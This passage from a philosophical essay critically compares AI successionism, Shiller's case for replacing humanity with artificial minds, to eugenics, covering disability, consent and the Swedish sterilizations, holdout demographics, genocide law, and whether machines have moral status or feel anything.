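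This contrast disappears when the choice is about who will exist. If someone can create either a life with a well-being of 50 or a different life with a well-being of 70, the person at 50 doesn't yet exist to be helped, and a concern for well-being favours the life at 70. A ranking of lives then leads to the same choice as a ranking of worth. Eugenicists were mainly concerned with such choices. So although Shiller avoids saying that some people matter more than others, his argument still implies that some human lives are better candidates for existence.

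His discussion of disability shows this clearly. He considers the objection that imperfection is good, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes and the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson. On this view, people who were perfectly rational and free of disease and disability would lose some of the depth that makes their lives valuable. Achieving difficult things may also be worthwhile, and that requires beings who find them difficult.

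Shiller agrees that good lives involve obstacles, but replies that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery and hindrance. We don't consider ourselves lucky to be prone to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that later financial success will mean more to them. Designers could also give artificial beings whatever imperfections turned out to be good for those beings. Designers could create beings who die, gamble, or search for love and usually fail to find it because of their own insecurities.

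This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human flaws are valuable because they make life harder. It doesn't answer Barnes's own argument that being disabled is a way of being different and does not by itself make a person worse off. On her view, disability isn't the kind of imperfection Shiller has in mind, and leaving it out of a design would not in itself improve anyone's life. Garland-Thomson goes further and argues for conserving disability because of what disabled people know and contribute. If they are right, Shiller is wrong to count disability among humanity's shortcomings. He could still point to ageing, cruelty and cancer, so their view weakens his case without defeating it.

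Shiller returns to disability when he discusses whether humans should continue for the sake of diversity. He argues that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to make the world more varied. A population may be richer for including people with debilitating conditions, he writes, but this doesn't mean that we ought to preserve such variety if it makes those people's lives worse. Likewise, we can value disability without thinking it permissible to disable someone. In effect, he treats humanity as a whole the way many people treat those with serious disabilities, as a group that adds something to the world but nobody should perpetuate for that reason.

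The comparison with disabling someone is weak. A person blinded by someone else has to give up plans and rebuild their life, but a child born human loses nothing by not being an artificial being, because that child could never have been one.

### Whether a preference for better lives devalues anyone

Defenders of selection reply that one can prefer better lives without devaluing anyone alive. A woman who takes folic acid during pregnancy to prevent spina bifida need not think that people with spina bifida matter less. Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane argue similarly about deafness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that a deaf person can flourish but think a life without deafness would be better, at least in present society. A successionist can likewise believe that human lives are often very good and that artificial lives could be better.

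This reply is logically right, and in one respect it works better for succession than for eugenics. A judgement about all humans doesn't lower anyone relative to their neighbours, the way a judgement that some families should have no more children does.

Disabled people have less reason to be reassured. If disease and disability are among the shortcomings that make human lives worse than artificial ones, the people who have them provide the clearest evidence for the argument. Shiller also allows for a gradual replacement, which could make their position worse. Suppose that each generation had half as many human children as the one before. Parents who still wanted a human child, and who accepted Savulescu's principle of Procreative Beneficence, would choose the embryo with the best prospects. If officials encouraged only some births to save resources, the same reasoning would lead them to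 favor the children they expected to live best. Disabled people might therefore disappear well before the rest of humanity. Shiller does not propose such selection and would let anyone have a child, but his reason for preferring better lives applies to every birth during the replacement.

Judging which lives are better is also harder than the three scores suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Sparrow's objection that each of the usual theories of well-being has strange implications for which child parents should choose. If well-being consists in pleasure, they should choose the child whose brain chemistry produces the most of it. If it consists in getting what you want, they should prefer a child with little ambition or curiosity, who will be easier to satisfy. Engineers could go much further than parents in creating beings that are easy to satisfy. If an artificial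 being wanted only to count to ten, and did so all day, it would have every desire fulfilled and so, by the second theory, would live better than almost any human.

A person's score can also reflect the world around them. If artificial minds reorganised work and public life to suit themselves, human lives might go worse for that reason alone. Someone could then cite the lower scores as evidence that humans should be replaced, even though the replacement already under way had helped cause them.

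### Succession for a select group

Some versions of succession openly divide humanity. Samuel spoke to an unnamed biologist at a symposium for supporters of a "worthy successor". He wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans, and then to control its own evolution and, through it, ours. By her account, he added that only a select group would make it through the transformation to the next stage. She guesses that he meant people privileged enough to attend such events. One person's remark is little evidence of how common the view is.

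A researcher from a large AI company, sitting beside her, thought it acceptable for no humans to survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and something of the human spirit would live on in them. His position is more extreme than the biologist's, but it resembles eugenics less because it doesn't favour any group of people.

For people who merge with AI, the change would be closer to a medical treatment than to eugenic replacement. People who freely declined and could go on living as before might have nothing to complain about. But if some people couldn't merge because they were too poor or because others judged them unsuitable, those who merged would benefit at their expense, much as happened under eugenics.

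The biologist Lee Silver described a similar division in *Remaking Eden* (1997). In his story, wealthy families improve their children's genes until society consists of the "GenRich" and the "Naturals". Silver nevertheless supported genetic enhancement. Other defenders reply that new technologies are usually expensive at first and become cheaper as more people buy them. This has been true of many inventions, but the reply is less convincing for merger with AI. People who bought the first mobile phones gained no power over those who bought theirs later. If the first people to merge became far more intelligent than everyone else, and their AI went on improving itself and them, others might be unable to catch up by the time the price fell.

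Merger would also make the trait argument a practical problem. The scores of 50 and 70 now belong to humans, and only an imaginary machine scores 200. After a partial merger, a person who used to score 70 might score 200 while her brother still scored 50. On Agar's account of weak thresholds, an improvement that large could give her a higher moral status than her brother, so the idea that protects equality among humans today would no longer do so. *Weak transhumanism* treats the likelihood of a serious debate about moral status as a sign that an enhancement is radical. It also mentions an argument that such an enhancement could lower a person's status rather than raise it. Buchanan would say that the brother and sister remained equals because both were still persons.

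Some AI developers already expect a society divided by jobs and wealth, though not by merger. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has spent time among AI developers in Silicon Valley, writes that one of their motives is to secure their own future in case a "permanent underclass" forms. Wanting to avoid poverty isn't eugenics, and these developers need not want anyone to die out. But if merger became possible in such a society, the underclass would probably receive it last. And if successionists also shared the old eugenic belief that some races are innately more intelligent than others, the select group would be a racial one.

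## Coercion and voluntary childlessness

The second large difference between Shiller's proposal and the eugenics that most people remember is that he would rely on agreement throughout, whereas Virginia could sterilize Carrie Buck without her consent. Shiller wants humanity replaced with AI but rejects "forcibly bringing about such a change against the wishes of currently existing people". Nobody would die early, and humanity would end through childlessness alone. He suggests that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have human children.

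His wording protects "currently existing people", but a gradual decline would take centuries, and most of the people who would live through it have not been born. Presumably he would respect their wishes too. He also says we should "engineer" our extinction, which suggests a plan and someone to carry it out. Whether such a plan could avoid force depends on what counts as force and how many people would refuse.

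### Threats, offers and consent

Coercion means making people do or undergo something by force, or by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. An offer gives people a new option and leaves them no worse off if they decline. Robert Nozick pointed out in his essay "Coercion" (1969) that we need a baseline to tell threats from offers, such as what would normally happen to the person. If a woman is entitled to leave an institution, an official who tells her that she can leave once she agrees to sterilization is threatening to keep her there, even though he seems to be offering her freedom.

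Pressure makes refusal disadvantageous, tiring or shameful without the use of threats. It includes repeated persuasion, misleading information and neighbours' disapproval.

Individual consent is a person's agreement to something that affects them, given with adequate understanding and a real chance to refuse. Collective consent is a group's agreement through a procedure such as a vote. It protects people much less because it usually binds even those who voted against the decision. Elected legislatures passed the sterilization laws in Virginia and Sweden, so the public had consented to them in this collective sense.

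### Eugenics as a creed

Galton hoped that eugenics would work mainly through public opinion. In a lecture to the Sociological Society in London in May 1904, he said that if people regarded eugenically unsuitable marriages with even the "unreasonable disfavor" that some felt towards marriages between cousins, "very few would be made". He also wanted a "golden book" of thriving families, so that the nation could honour parents for their children's achievements. He expected eugenics to begin as an academic question, then become a practical one, and finally enter the national conscience "like a new religion". He warned that hasty action would discredit it.

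One of Galton's listeners, Dr Mercier, doubted that anyone knew enough about heredity to say which marriages were suitable. He compared the task to the work of the family councils in Swift, which arranged marriages "without consulting the individuals most concerned". Galton had not proposed such councils, but Mercier saw that approving of some marriages could easily lead to arranging them.

A creed of this kind leaves people legally free and appeals to their conscience. Shiller's proposal would have to do the same, since he asks people to have "the grace to step out of the way". A right to have a child doesn't protect parents from blame for having one. Travis Rieder, one of the philosophers whom Cavaliere discusses, argues that overpopulation gives people "procreation-limiting duties", and that morality may require a smaller family than they have a right to. If most people came to think it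 wrong to have human children at all, a pregnant woman would be within her rights, but many of her neighbours would think her selfish. That would put pressure on her, but many moral causes, including vegetarianism, put pressure on people in this way, and few would call them coercive.

### What "voluntary" meant in Sweden

Sweden's sterilization laws show how far written consent can differ from free choice. *Steriliseringsfrågan i Sverige 1935-1975* (1999), the report of the state inquiry 1997 års steriliseringsutredning under Carl-Gustaf Andrén, describes the rules. The Act of 1934 covered only people whom officials considered incapable of understanding the operation, so nobody sterilized under it had consented. The Act of 1941 normally required the person's application or written consent. It allowed sterilization on eugenic grounds, on social grounds if someone was clearly unfit to bring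 up children, and, for women, on medical grounds. Neither Act permitted physical force, but the National Board of Health encouraged persuasion, especially by the staff of institutions.

More than 90 per cent of the applications carried the person's own signature. 1997 års steriliseringsutredning nevertheless concluded that a signature could not show whether someone had agreed freely, because officials had attached the operation to things that people badly needed:

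- Institutions made it a condition of discharge, or of privileges such as leave. The parliamentary ombudsman objected in 1947 that the law gave no support for this.
- A woman could have an abortion on eugenic grounds only if doctors sterilized her at the same time.
- People with epilepsy needed special permission to marry, and the authorities could demand sterilization first. This ban on marriage lasted until 1969.
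- In the 1940s some women could receive a means-tested maternity benefit only if they agreed to sterilization.

Minors could sign for themselves at any age, and doctors sterilized some of them against the wishes of their guardians. Outside the institutions, physicians labelled many people feeble-minded on little evidence, and the inquiry judged that these people generally had very little influence over the decision to sterilize them.

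According to Wikipedia's *Compulsory sterilisation in Sweden*, Mattias Tydén, a historian who worked for the inquiry, estimated that about 15,000 people had agreed to sterilization as a condition of release and another 5,500 to 6,000 under other kinds of pressure. Together they make up about a third of the 63,000. He counted 30,000 operations as voluntary and on the applicants' own initiative. Other evidence suggests that many people wanted the operation. In follow-up studies from around 1960, nearly 80 per cent of patients were fully satisfied. After a new law left the choice to individuals in 1976, the number of sterilizations rose from fewer than 2,000 a year to nearly 8,000.

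Most of the Swedish conditions looked like offers, because an official gave a woman something she wanted in return for her signature. They were closer to threats when she should have had the benefit, the wedding or her freedom without giving up anything. To judge whether childlessness under Shiller's plan would be voluntary, we therefore need to know what would happen to people who refused. If a government that accepted his thesis gave housing only to couples who promised to have no human children, it would be acting much as Sweden did with its maternity benefit. Even without such a rule, land and energy could become so expensive that most people could not afford a child. Shiller could hardly call their childlessness a free choice, even though no one had threatened them.

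### Whether eugenics without force was innocent

If coercion was all that was wrong with eugenics, there was nothing wrong with Galton's creed or the family contests at American county fairs, since neither coerced anyone. Some philosophers come fairly close to accepting this. Cavaliere describes two camps, one of which gives most weight to coercion and includes Agar, Glover, John Robertson, and Savulescu and Kahane. The other, which includes Sparrow, Garland-Thomson, Dorothy Roberts and Michael Sandel, holds that gentler means would not have made eugenics acceptable. Sparrow also argues that the state still intervenes in reproduction when it makes certain screening tests available.

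Jonathan Anomaly goes further than most in reclaiming the word "eugenics". In *Defending eugenics*, he writes that a defence of eugenics need not endorse coercion by the state, and he recommends free contraception and publicly funded genetic counselling. But he also sees reasons in principle to pay some people not to have children and to require parents to hold a licence, though he worries that officials would abuse such schemes and that a black market in pregnancies would develop. Licensing is coercive, because it can only work if people who have children without a licence face consequences, so Anomaly takes seriously a kind of policy that he says a defence of eugenics need not endorse.

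He reaches this conclusion by treating reproduction as a collective action problem, in which each person does what suits them and most people end up worse off than if they had all acted differently. He argues that states may sometimes compel people to cooperate in such cases, as they do with vaccination.

Those who think eugenics was wrong for reasons beyond coercion have the stronger argument. Judges who gave a family a medal for its supposedly superior blood forced nobody, but they encouraged the contempt that made sterilization laws acceptable. They did much less wrong than the surgeons who carried out the sterilizations. If Shiller's proposal involves no force, it avoids the most serious objection to eugenics, though the milder ones remain open to debate. But his proposal works only if everyone chooses not to have children, whereas a eugenicist could succeed in part.

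### The arithmetic of holdouts

Suppose people accept Shiller's argument and every woman has one child. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, so each generation is 1/2.1, or about 48 per cent, as large as the one before. If we start from 8.2 billion people, roughly today's population, and treat each generation as the whole population, 8.2 billion ÷ 2.1ⁿ people remain after *n* generations. The result falls below one person after 31 generations, or about 930 years at 30 years per generation.

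Suppose that 1 per cent of people, or 82 million, disagree, and that their descendants do too. If they have 2.1 children per woman, their numbers stay the same while everyone else's shrink. If they have three, their numbers grow by 43 per cent each generation.

| Generations (years) | All women have 1 child | 1 per cent keep to 2.1 | 1 per cent have 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
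| 5 (150) | 200 million | 280 million | 690 million |
| 10 (300) | 4.9 million | 87 million | 2.9 billion |
| 13 (390) | 530,000 | 83 million | 8.5 billion |

At three children per woman, the descendants of the people who refused are a majority after five generations and bring humanity back to its present size after about 13.

Many children leave the communities with the largest families. But a group with three children per woman keeps its numbers even if 30 per cent of each generation leave, since 70 per cent of 3 is 2.1, roughly the replacement rate. The group could also begin with far fewer than 82 million people. A thousand people who had three children per woman would have 8.2 billion descendants after about 45 generations, if there were enough land and food. These calculations are not forecasts, because birth rates change and resources run out, but they illustrate how few people would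 have to refuse childlessness to prevent extinction.

Shiller's other route, in which a single generation has only artificial children, would be much quicker. It would need the agreement only of people who could still have children, but of every one of them. If one person in a million refused, that would leave about 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion, and they could probably restart the human population if they found one another. Each person would give up less under the gradual route, since everyone can have a child, but every family line would have to keep to it for nine centuries.

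The gradual route also leaves the last generations with less choice than the first. After 20 generations fewer than 3,000 people would remain, and humanity would be the size of a village for its last three centuries. These people would not have agreed to the decline and would find it hard to reverse. Shiller's condition that the last humans live in reasonable comfort would therefore have to hold for about ten generations, whose members might struggle to find a partner or keep a school open.

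A defender of Shiller could reply that attitudes would change. After centuries among artificial neighbours who were wiser and kinder than people, perhaps nobody would want a human child, and there would be no holdouts to worry about. This is possible, but voluntary decline makes it less likely, because people who accept the argument would have no children and later generations would descend from those who reject it.

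In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that if a society appeals to conscience to limit births, people with a conscience will have fewer children than people without one, and in time the second group will replace the first. He borrowed this argument from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin, who was a grandson of Charles Darwin and led Britain's Eugenics Society in the 1950s. Hardin concluded that appeals to conscience would fail and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected" instead.

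Eugenicists had long made a similar complaint. They feared that prudent people would have small families and be outnumbered by the descendants of the reckless, and this fear helped move them from persuasion to legislation. Successionists would have a better reason to turn to coercion, because the eugenicists' predictions of degeneration were wrong, whereas a plan for voluntary extinction would fail if a small minority kept having children. Its supporters would therefore have to accept that some humans survive, or stop relying on consent.

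### A token population

Shiller already partly accepts survivors, since he allows for a token human population for the sake of diversity. In the worked example of ten billion future lives, keeping 1 per cent of the humans would reduce the gain from replacement only from 300 billion points to 297 billion. Artificial minds would still be the main inheritors of the future, which is all that AI succession requires, and nobody would have to force the last families to give up having children.

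But the number would have to stay small, and without limits on births the community might not remain a token for long. A million people with three children per woman would grow to 8.2 billion in about 26 generations, and the resources they needed would no longer be available to artificial creatures. Whoever limited births would have to decide which members could have children. That would be negative eugenics in the ordinary sense, practised on a small human minority by or for a far more powerful population.

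The token humans might instead lose interest in having children, and someone who valued them for the sake of diversity would then have a reason to press them to continue. Swedish officials who refused to sterilize women of good reputation reasoned similarly, believing that the population needed those women's children whether or not the women wanted to have them. Shiller proposes none of this, and his respect for reproductive autonomy counts against it. But if that autonomy were respected, the size of the human population would depend on people's own choices, and he could not promise that humanity would end or that it would stay small.

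### Agreement as a species

Shiller describes replacement as the decent thing for us to do "as a species". Humanity could perhaps consent collectively, but only through its members, so someone would have to choose a procedure for reaching agreement.

If the procedure required unanimity, any one person could block the plan, which seems a reasonable power to give people over something as final as extinction. If a majority were enough, 8.1 billion people could vote to end humanity and the other 82 million would have to comply. A majority can fairly impose taxes and speed limits on a minority, but a vote that would deprive people of children is much harder to justify, and the losers could not campaign to reverse it later if there were no later generations.

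A vote would not settle the matter for long. In the example where the dissenters have three children per woman, about 70 per cent of the people alive after five generations descend from them. If these descendants still thought as their ancestors did, they would easily win a second vote. The first majority could prevent this only by binding people who had not been born when it voted, and those people might reasonably ask why their great-great-grandparents' opinion should count for more than their own. Any later generation can reverse a decision against extinction, which is a good reason to demand more agreement for extinction than for carrying on.

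### Building powerful AI

Many people who welcome succession expect it to happen through a takeover by more capable machines, not through childlessness. Shiller's assurances about consent don't apply to these versions, because a takeover wouldn't depend on persuading couples to remain childless.

People consent only to what they understand themselves to be agreeing to. Millions of people choose to use AI systems, and their money pays for the next ones, but this does not mean they consent to humanity's replacement. A person who pays for help with their email has not agreed to give up humanity's place in the world, just as someone who bought a car in 1920 did not agree to a warmer climate. If a developer hoped that machines would replace humanity but sold them as assistants, the customers would not have consented to the replacement.

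People also need to be able to refuse. Altman has written that the wonders of the "intelligence age" will become routine "and then table stakes", the minimum a player must put down to join a card game. In *Beginning the intelligence age*, published by The Immanent Frame, Suzanne van Geuns comments that this is a game "we can no longer leave". Altman was describing progress, not extinction. But if people had to rely on AI to keep a job or deal with a public office, their reliance would be weak evidence that they wanted it. A Swedish patient's signature was similarly weak evidence of consent if the patient signed in the hope of going home.

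Suppose a company builds an AI system that has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 99 per cent chance of making people richer and healthier. Strictly speaking, the company isn't coercing anyone, because it isn't threatening people to make them do something. In one respect, though, it treats them worse than a coercer would, because people who are threatened can avoid the harm by complying, while the company exposes them to the danger whatever they do.

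Imposing a risk on people without their consent isn't always wrong. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day, and if they needed every pedestrian's permission, nobody could drive. We accept this because most people benefit from traffic, governments can make it safer, and courts can compensate the injured. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The risk is also far larger, since a 1 per cent chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Someone who has never used the AI system faces the same danger as its maker.

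Supporters can reply, as Andreessen does, that delay also leads to deaths. They can add that a ban too would be imposed on people who never agreed to it, and that someone with a fatal illness might gladly accept a 1 per cent risk for the prospect of a cure. They are right that neither course can have everyone's consent. But a surgeon who believes that an operation will probably save a patient still has to ask first. When we can't ask each person separately, the nearest substitute is a decision by institutions that answer to the people at risk. No single company can provide this, and neither can any one country's parliament, because the danger would extend to people who never voted for that parliament.

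Developers who would welcome human extinction are closer to eugenic officials than developers who misjudge its likelihood, because they act on their own view of which beings should populate the earth, without the agreement of the people who would be replaced. Virginia at least gave Carrie Buck notice and a hearing before sterilizing her, though these did little to protect her.

### Preventing births in one group and in all

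Article II of the Genocide Convention, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, lists "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group" among the acts that can amount to genocide. Such measures are genocide only if the person responsible intends to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnical, racial or religious group "as such".

Childlessness as Shiller describes it falls outside the Genocide Convention's clause on "imposing measures intended to prevent births" within a group, because nobody imposes it. Strong enough pressure not to have children might fall within the clause. In its 1998 judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu, the international tribunal for Rwanda held that such measures can be mental as well as physical, for example when threats or trauma lead members of a group not to have children.

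The Convention's list of protected groups doesn't include disabled people or the poor, so the clause would not have protected most of the people whom officials sterilized as "feeble-minded" unless officials had also chosen them for their nationality, race or religion. Humanity as a whole isn't on the list either. A world government that forbade all births would bring every nation and religion to an end, but a prosecutor would find it hard to show that it meant to destroy any of them "as such", because the ban would not single out any one group.

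That doesn't make such a policy lawful or any less wrong. The 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court counts enforced sterilization as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on any civilian population, whichever group the victims belong to. A policy that applied to everyone would lack the contempt for particular groups that made eugenics so ugly, but each woman sterilized by force would suffer the same injury as Carrie Buck, even if everyone else suffered it too.

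A policy that applies to everyone might also affect some groups much more than others. Cavaliere argues that plans to change the size of a population are hard to separate from plans to change who belongs to it, because people's interests influence their views on who should have children and how many. If officials offered people money not to have children, poor people would have more reason to accept, and a formally voluntary decline would begin with them.

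If humanity were dying out through voluntary childlessness, many of the last people still having children would probably belong to communities that regard children as a blessing or a religious duty, since such communities often have large families and pass their convictions on. If supporters of extinction then gave up on consent, they would be imposing measures to prevent births within particular religious groups. They could say that they objected to the births and not to the religion, and a court might have to decide whether that was a defence to a charge of genocide.

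## Who counts morally: excluding people and including machines

The third difference concerns the moral circle, the set of beings to whom people grant moral status. Eugenics at its worst excluded human beings from the circle, while successionists ask people to include artificial minds. That makes succession sound more like the abolition of slavery than like eugenics. But including machines doesn't require humans to give way to them, so successionists need a further argument for why humans should.

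### Life unworthy of life

In 1920 Karl Binding and Alfred Hoche published a short book whose title means *Permission for the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Life*. Binding, the lawyer, asked whether some human lives had permanently lost all value, both to the people living them and to society. He thought the law should permit the killing of three groups: dying or badly wounded people who asked for death, people with incurable mental disabilities, and people left unconscious by an injury who would wake only to misery.

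The psychiatrist Hoche called many institutional patients "mentally dead". He said that they lacked self-awareness and so could make no claim to life, and that pity for them was misplaced. He calculated that care cost about 1,300 marks a year for each patient, and called them "ballast existences".

Binding and Hoche did not argue from heredity, but the Nazi regime took up their phrase. The regime's contempt extended beyond patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also sent communists, Roma, gay people and Jews to concentration camps as members of supposedly inferior groups.

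Most eugenicists did not go this far. Virginia gave Carrie Buck's interests far too little weight, but it did give her a hearing, which nobody would think of giving to a being with no moral status. Hoche's extreme view is still useful for the comparison because he reached it by picking a mental capacity, deciding that certain people lacked it, and concluding that they didn't count. Successionists also pick a mental capacity, but they expect machines to have it and conclude that machines would count.

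### From animals to machines

The argument for counting machines morally grew out of an argument about animals. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" around 1970, and Peter Singer popularized it. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition of it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species.

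In *All Animals are Equal*, Singer recalls how the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's rights in the 1790s by arguing that her reasons would work just as well for dogs, cats and horses. Taylor thought this showed her reasons were bad, but Singer thinks animals do have a claim to equality, though not to the same treatment as people. A dog has no use for a vote, but it has an interest in not being kicked, and that interest should count as much as a similar interest of ours.

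Singer supports this with an account of human equality, which *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes. In his view, the claim that people are equal "does not depend on intelligence, moral capacity, physical strength" or similar facts. It is a moral ideal about how to treat people, so no discovery about their abilities could refute it. If a clever person's headache matters no more than a slow person's, a pig's lower intelligence is no reason to ignore its pain. Superintelligence is also no reason to give a machine's pain extra weight, so a successionist who relies on Singer can't use the argument from superior intelligence.

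If species is irrelevant, the material a mind is made of seems irrelevant too. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Grau describes a thought experiment by Julian Savulescu in which we discover that half the people we know are based on silicon instead of carbon. Savulescu thinks we probably wouldn't be very bothered. A man who learned this about his sister would be unlikely to conclude that her toothache no longer mattered.

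This is convincing as a moral claim, but it doesn't show that silicon can support a mind, because the thought experiment assumes that the silicon people feel what we feel. Someone can agree that a feeling machine would count fully and still believe that only living things have feelings.

The choice of capacity required for moral standing also matters. *All Animals are Equal* uses the capacity to suffer, which nearly everyone in Hoche's institutions had. But Singer also gives weight to self-awareness when deciding whom we may kill. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2008) points out that anyone who uses such a test has to apply it to each individual. Under the definition of a person that Singer takes from Michael Tooley, someone with severe dementia is no longer a person. A rule that required self-awareness could therefore include an articulate machine and exclude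 a human with severe dementia. Singer would still count that patient's suffering, whereas Hoche denied that such patients suffered. But if successionists want to widen the moral circle without making Hoche's mistake, the capacity to feel is a much safer condition than self-awareness.

### Larry Page and Elon Musk

In 2015 Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider article that places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday celebration, where Page accused him of preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." The physicist Max Tegmark described a similar argument between them in *Life 3.0* (2017). By his account, Page used "speciesist" for people who treat some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon.

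Musk told the story again in court in April 2026, when he was suing OpenAI, which he had helped found. According to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026), Musk said that OpenAI existed because of this insult. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that Musk also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived.

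The evidence that Page said this is weak. Musk was describing a private conversation many years later, in a lawsuit seeking more than $150 billion, and showing that he had founded OpenAI to protect the public suited his case. Tegmark supports his account of the insult, but in *Life 3.0* Musk presses Page to explain why he is so confident that digital life won't destroy everything people care about. Someone that confident expects humans to be safe, which is different from not minding if they die.

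Whatever Page said, he could be right that digital minds should count morally, but that wouldn't make it acceptable for them to wipe out humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the insult as meaning that Musk cares more about humans than about "a potentially sentient AI". Perhaps he does, but someone who gave human and digital interests equal weight would still be horrified by the killing of eight billion people.

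### Status and priority

"Widening the circle" can mean granting a being moral status, so that its interests count in their own right. It can also mean giving that being priority over those already in the circle.

Suppose Ruth becomes convinced that her household robot feels as much as she does. She stops making it work through the night, refuses to let a technician erase its memory, and campaigns for a law that would let robots own property. The robot then tells her that it would enjoy the house more than she does, and asks her to move out. Ruth can refuse without contradicting herself, because she would also refuse a human lodger who made the same request. Full moral status gives the robot the same claims as the lodger, who has no claim to her house just because he would enjoy it more.

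People can respond to artificial minds in the same way, by granting them full moral status while still rejecting replacement. No group's gaining that status has ever required the other groups to disappear. Men kept the vote when British women gained it on equal terms in 1928. The abolition of slavery in the United States ended slaveholders' power over the people they had enslaved, but did not require slaveholders to stop having children.

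People who already counted morally did lose something when others were included, and they might lose a great deal if machines were included too. If AI systems had full moral status, companies could no longer own them, copy them at will, or delete them when a newer version came out. If they also became citizens, they might outvote humans. Many people would resent these large changes, but human extinction would be a much greater loss.

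In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) argues from biology that new forms of life don't require the end of older ones. Bacteria survived and found new places to live after cells with a nucleus evolved, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He thinks both critics and supporters of a posthuman future tend to forget this. His examples show that coexistence is possible, but not that it is likely between creatures who want the same things. The other hominid species, humanity's closest relatives, have disappeared, and Williams remarks that this was "probably with our assistance".

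### Equal concern when resources are short

Successionists can answer that granting machines moral status leads to giving them priority when resources are scarce. If everyone's interests count equally, resources should go to whoever gains most from them. Suppose a human gains 3 points of well-being from each unit of energy and a machine gains 9. If they have ten units between them, total well-being is highest when the machine gets all ten and the human gets none, even though the human's interests counted equally.

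In 1974, Robert Nozick used an imaginary creature of this kind, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such creatures "super-beneficiaries" in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) and treat them as a practical possibility.

But equal concern can be understood in other ways:

| What equal concern requires | Units for the human | Units for the machine | Well-being (human, machine) |
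|---|---|---|---|
| The highest total | 0 | 10 | 0, 90 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 15, 45 |
| Equal well-being | 7.5 | 2.5 | 22.5, 22.5 |

Only the first rule leaves the human with nothing, so successionists have to defend it, but it looks bad when we apply it to people. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen considered a disabled person who gets half as much well-being as someone else from any given income. A government that wanted the highest total well-being would give her less money than the other person, so she would have a lower income and also get less from it. Most people think she should get at least as much money. The rule successionists need would therefore disadvantage many of the people whom eugenicists despised, even in a world with no machines.

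The first rule also doesn't always favour replacement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the rest. The total would be almost as high as if the digital minds had everything. Humans might also find this nearly as good as having everything themselves, since they need only so much. But the compromise depends on resources from far beyond Earth, because a ten-thousandth of today's farmland could not feed eight billion people.

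Equal shares would protect humans only while there were few machines. If someone made 820 billion copies of an artificial mind and each received the same share as a person, 8.2 billion humans would have about 1 per cent of the total. But it isn't clear how many members these copies would add to the moral circle. Alexander doubts that many copies of a system like GPT working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind, and a single mind might be owed only one share.

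People who would grant machines full moral status therefore have a strong reason to limit how many anyone makes. The limit would have to be set before the machines are made, because deleting minds with full moral status would be killing them. Such a limit would wrong nobody if, as Frick argues, a possible being's happiness gives us no reason to create it.

### A wider philanthropy

Eugenicists also said they were widening moral concern. In "Eugenics as a Factor in Religion" (1905), Galton wrote that eugenic belief "extends the function of philanthropy to future generations" but "sternly forbids" sentimental charity that harms the race. He thus treated concern for future generations as a reason to do less for some living people.

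Like the future children Galton spoke for, the artificial minds that successionists want to benefit mostly don't exist yet. The great movements that widened the moral circle in the past were for people who already existed, suffered from their exclusion, and could say so, such as enslaved people and women. Williams observes that oppressed groups come of age when they speak for themselves, while other animals will always depend on humans as their trustees. Artificial minds might one day speak for themselves, but until they exist, successionists have to speak for them.

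Concern for future beings isn't suspect in itself, as Shiller's example of global warming showed. Galton went wrong by using concern for future people to lower the standing of living ones. Shiller's proposal doesn't do this if people really are free to refuse it, since everyone alive keeps all their rights. A developer who risked billions of lives for the sake of future machines would be much closer to Galton in this respect, but would go well beyond what he proposed.

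### Whether machines feel anything

Including machines expands the group of beings who count morally only if the machines are sentient, meaning they can feel. Replacing humanity with machines that felt nothing would remove eight billion people from that group without adding anyone.

Research published in 2025 did not settle whether machines can feel. The Cogitate Consortium, a large group of neuroscientists, tested two leading theories of consciousness on 256 people and reported in *Nature* that the results conflicted with important predictions of both. Without an agreed theory to check AI systems against, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* looking for features that several theories associate with consciousness. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are poor evidence that it has any, because it learned to talk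 from people who describe theirs.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted concepts into the internal activity of the company's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests they have a limited ability to monitor themselves, but a system could do that without feeling anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case more powerful computers won't make AI conscious. The philosopher Tom McClelland thinks we have no good evidence either way and may never have any.

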